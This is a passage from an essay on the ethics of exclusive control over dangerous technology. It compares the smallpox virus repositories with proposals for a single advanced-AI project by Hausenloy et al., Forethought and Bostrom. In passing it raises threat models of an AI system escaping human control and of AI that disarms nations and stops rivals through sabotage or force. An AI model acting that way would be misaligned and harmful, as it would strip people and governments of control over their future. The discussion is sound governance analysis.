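Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now keep the live virus, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk. Every other laboratory was supposed to destroy its samples or hand them over, and by 1984 no other known collections remained.

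In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease in a University of Birmingham building that contained a smallpox laboratory. She died a month later. WHO inspectors had already told the laboratory's head that its facilities did not meet WHO standards, and an official inquiry later found serious safety failings. Better-run laboratories were less likely to have such an accident, but her case showed that any laboratory with the virus could start a new epidemic once the disease had disappeared elsewhere.

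The two holders may work with the virus only within narrow limits. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and WHO inspectors regularly check safety at both sites. The organisation also recommends that no other institution hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. But it has no police and depends on national governments to apply the ban. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. American officials moved them to Atlanta and later destroyed them in the presence of WHO observers. No force was needed because the government responsible for the building already accepted the rule.

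If the only aim were to prevent a leak, one smallpox repository would be safer than two. The second exists largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both had collections and neither was likely to leave the virus entirely to the other. This arrangement is more modest than exclusive control by one body, and has lasted more than forty years.

Exclusion also harms outsiders unusually little. No one has smallpox, and manufacturers make the vaccine from a different virus, so a country can protect its people without help from the laboratories in Atlanta or Novosibirsk. A theory of justice on which the Agency is wrong to block treatment of a disease that kills 40,000 people a year gives much less reason to object to exclusive control of the smallpox virus.

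The main dispute is whether anyone should hold the virus at all. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, recommended destroying the remaining stocks by June 1999. It postponed the date, and in 2002 it allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for further research. When the United States and Russia asked for five more years in 2011, Iran and some other countries objected. The Assembly agreed to return to the question in 2014, and then postponed the decision again.

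Those who favour destroying the remaining smallpox stocks say that scientists have already sequenced the virus and can do a great deal without live samples, and that destruction would prevent anyone from leaking or stealing the virus from those stocks. Their opponents answer that researchers need the live virus to test drugs and vaccines, and that a government or terrorist group might have a hidden stock. They can point to the first drug for treating smallpox, which the United States approved in 2018.

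In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA it had ordered by mail. If someone could do the same with smallpox, destroying the known stocks would not remove the danger, and researchers who urgently needed the virus could make it again. This possibility weakens both the argument for destroying the stocks and the argument for keeping them.

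The founders had some trouble explaining why a ban should not cover them too. The two smallpox laboratories have to explain the same thing, and their answer depends on research that only they can do. Critics can reasonably suspect that such research will always need a few more years. But the holders have to defend the research before an Assembly in which countries without the virus have most of the votes. That is better accountability than the Agency offered, though it is limited because the Assembly can only recommend destroying the virus, and American and Russian staff would have to do it.

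### One project for advanced AI

The closest published proposal to the Agency is probably the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described in a 2023 paper of the same name. The consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on everyone else's advanced AI projects but let people build narrower systems. The members would share the benefits among themselves.

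The justification is safety. If an advanced system escaped human control, it might kill everyone, so one secure and careful project is better than many. This supports the consortium's claim to operate and, if the argument about numbers succeeds, its claim to exclude others. The paper sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, so the third claim remains undefended. A country that refused to join would get no share of the benefits and have no say in running the consortium, but the ban would still apply to it.

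The consortium would also find it harder to use the detection argument from 1946. If only the Authority may refine uranium, a refinery run by anyone else is suspicious in itself, but a large data centre can run a streaming service, forecast the weather or train an AI system. Inspectors would have to look inside many lawful buildings to find a forbidden activity, a task Oppenheimer's group wanted to spare them. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments can monitor nuclear development more easily than AI development, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. Private companies also lead the development of AI, which already has great economic value.

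Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, further weapons add much less to its security, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Rivals may therefore be less willing to settle for parity, or to trust a holder that promises to stop developing more capable AI.

AI could also produce exclusive control without any treaty. Forethought's January 2026 note on world government, labelled as work in progress, describes what could happen if AGI rapidly led to superintelligence. The first project's governing board would decide whom its systems obeyed. Those systems might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop rivals through sabotage, persuasion or force. A body with only a liberty to operate could then exclude everyone else in practice, even though it never had the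 right to forbid them. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project needs other people.

Forethought argues that this possibility makes several features more desirable, but doesn't claim they are best overall. Governments should lead the project, because company boards weren't designed to exercise political power. Several governments should take part, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. They should be democracies with fixed voting shares, and their agreement should expire after a set number of years, as the satellite organisation Intelsat's first agreement did. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty.

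One of Forethought's three reasons for leaving the other countries out is that the United States is unlikely to accept a project that all countries govern, because it would lose too much power. This reason relies on the narrower sense of "feasible" from Arneson's discussion, in which the best alternative counts as infeasible if a prospective holder refuses it. The reason may be good political advice, but it doesn't make the smaller coalition legitimate.

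Another reason is moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting orders of magnitude might be a sensible way to estimate how many moral outlooks a project would consider, since the next billion people will share many of the views already represented. But it is a poor way to measure who has a say, because a coalition representing 800 million people would leave 90% of humanity with no vote in what might become their government.

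The remaining reason for exclusion comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did. A consequentialist might reasonably worry about giving everyone a vote, but these figures are no reason to exclude someone in a country outside the project who rejects military rule and has worked for decades to prevent it.

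Including several governments may also be worse for outsiders in one respect. Forethought observes that other countries might restrain a leading project by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it would be stronger and might contain the whole supply chain. Its members could check one another, but everyone else would depend more on the coalition's assurances. It is hard to see what would make those assurances credible once the project could disarm anyone who objected.

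Some critics compare a single successful AI project to the One Ring, which in Tolkien's novels gives its owner power over everyone else. They worry that this power would corrupt its holder by removing the social pressures that normally keep people decent. They also object that, even if the holder stayed good, the project would suddenly take away the power that other countries, organisations and people had over their own future. They think there is something wrong with this even if many of those people were later happy with the result. Influence gained by persuading people or selling them things is different, because people can refuse.

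This objection seems right about the scenario Forethought describes, and much weaker when applied to ordinary commercial success. Railways took power and money from canal companies, and few people think the railway builders wronged them. But the canal owners could still vote, go to court and buy shares in a railway. A country that had lost the ability to defend itself or negotiate would have no comparable way to recover.

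The objection applies to running the technology as well as to the ban. If running it would by itself disempower everyone else, the project can't justify doing so by promising to leave rivals alone. The critics concede that a single project may still be the best available option. Like Lazar, they think strong reasons can override such an objection without fully answering it.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes reducing exclusion by selling shares. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could invest in them. Foreign rivals would get some of the profits and votes, so they would have less reason to race or to attack the project.

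Only the version with a single leading company comes close to exclusive control. Governments could subsidise that company and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and it could buy rivals without facing antitrust action. The version with several companies has none of these provisions. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better, and most of his reasons for open investment apply to both. Those shared reasons support a company's claim to operate, but holding back its competitors would require a separate argument.

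He compares the model with a project run by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, the project's Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates that world stock ownership is also very unequal, but less so, at 0.90 to 0.92.

Influence could be much more concentrated than profits, however. Bostrom gives the example of a company whose shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would control 91% of the votes. He says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but a company could follow the model's basic outline and still leave nearly all decisions to a few people.

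The poorest people would have almost no influence in any case. Bostrom calls this unfortunate and asks what the realistic alternative is. That is a good reply to someone who prefers a project run by one country, where most of the poorest people would have no influence. It is less persuasive against a UN project, which he thinks would be more inclusive but also slow and difficult to establish.

As one safeguard, he suggests placing the company's data centres in several countries, so that the United States could not easily seize the whole enterprise and other governments could take the sites on their own territory if the company broke its promises. This closely resembles the 1946 plan, in which Oppenheimer's group proposed scattering atomic plants across countries for much the same purpose. In both cases, the protection would mainly benefit the countries that had a site.

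None of these AI projects exists. OpenAI did impose a much narrower restriction in September 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The company said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

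In Hohfeld's terms, OpenAI was exercising a liberty to decide whom to serve. Its decision put no duty on other companies to refrain from building a model with the same abilities, and OpenAI had no power to inspect or close their laboratories. The restriction could still be unwise or unfair, for example if it kept useful tools from people who defend hospitals against hackers. Lazar would also ask why a private company should make that choice. But even if OpenAI was right to limit access, it would not follow that it could forbid rivals to develop the same technology.

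| Case | Consequentialist accounts | Justice-based accounts | Proceduralism | Rights-based accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Good case for a monopoly on bomb material, because forbidden plants are easy to recognise | Protects physical security, but mostly for countries with a plant | UN oversight helps, but the Soviet Union would be a persistent minority | Binds countries that sign, while others may have to stop only what endangers people |
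| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Supports having few nuclear states, but not these five | Unequal burdens require real progress on disarmament | The five judge their own compliance | Members consented and can leave |
| Smallpox repositories | Supports very few holders, and perhaps none | Exclusion costs outsiders little | Every WHO member can vote on destruction, but two governments would have to carry it out | Governments agreed to the ban, and a leak could harm anyone |
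| Multinational AGI Consortium | Works only if several regulated projects would be more dangerous | Non-members would bear the ban without sharing the benefits | Non-members would have no say | Stopping dangerous projects may be permissible, but not safe ones |
| Forethought's coalition of democracies | Probably better than control by one country if AI improves very quickly | Requires large benefits for outsiders | Most of humanity might have no vote | Outsiders would depend on assurances they could not enforce |
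| Bostrom's single leading company | May be the most practical option, but the case for hindering rivals is separate | Spreads profits more widely than a national project, though the poor get little | Votes depend on wealth and share class | Owners may run their company, but this gives them no right to exclude rivals |
| Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra | Reduces misuse, but may also hinder defenders | Depends on who gets access and who needs it | One company decides alone | OpenAI may choose its users, and its rivals remain free |
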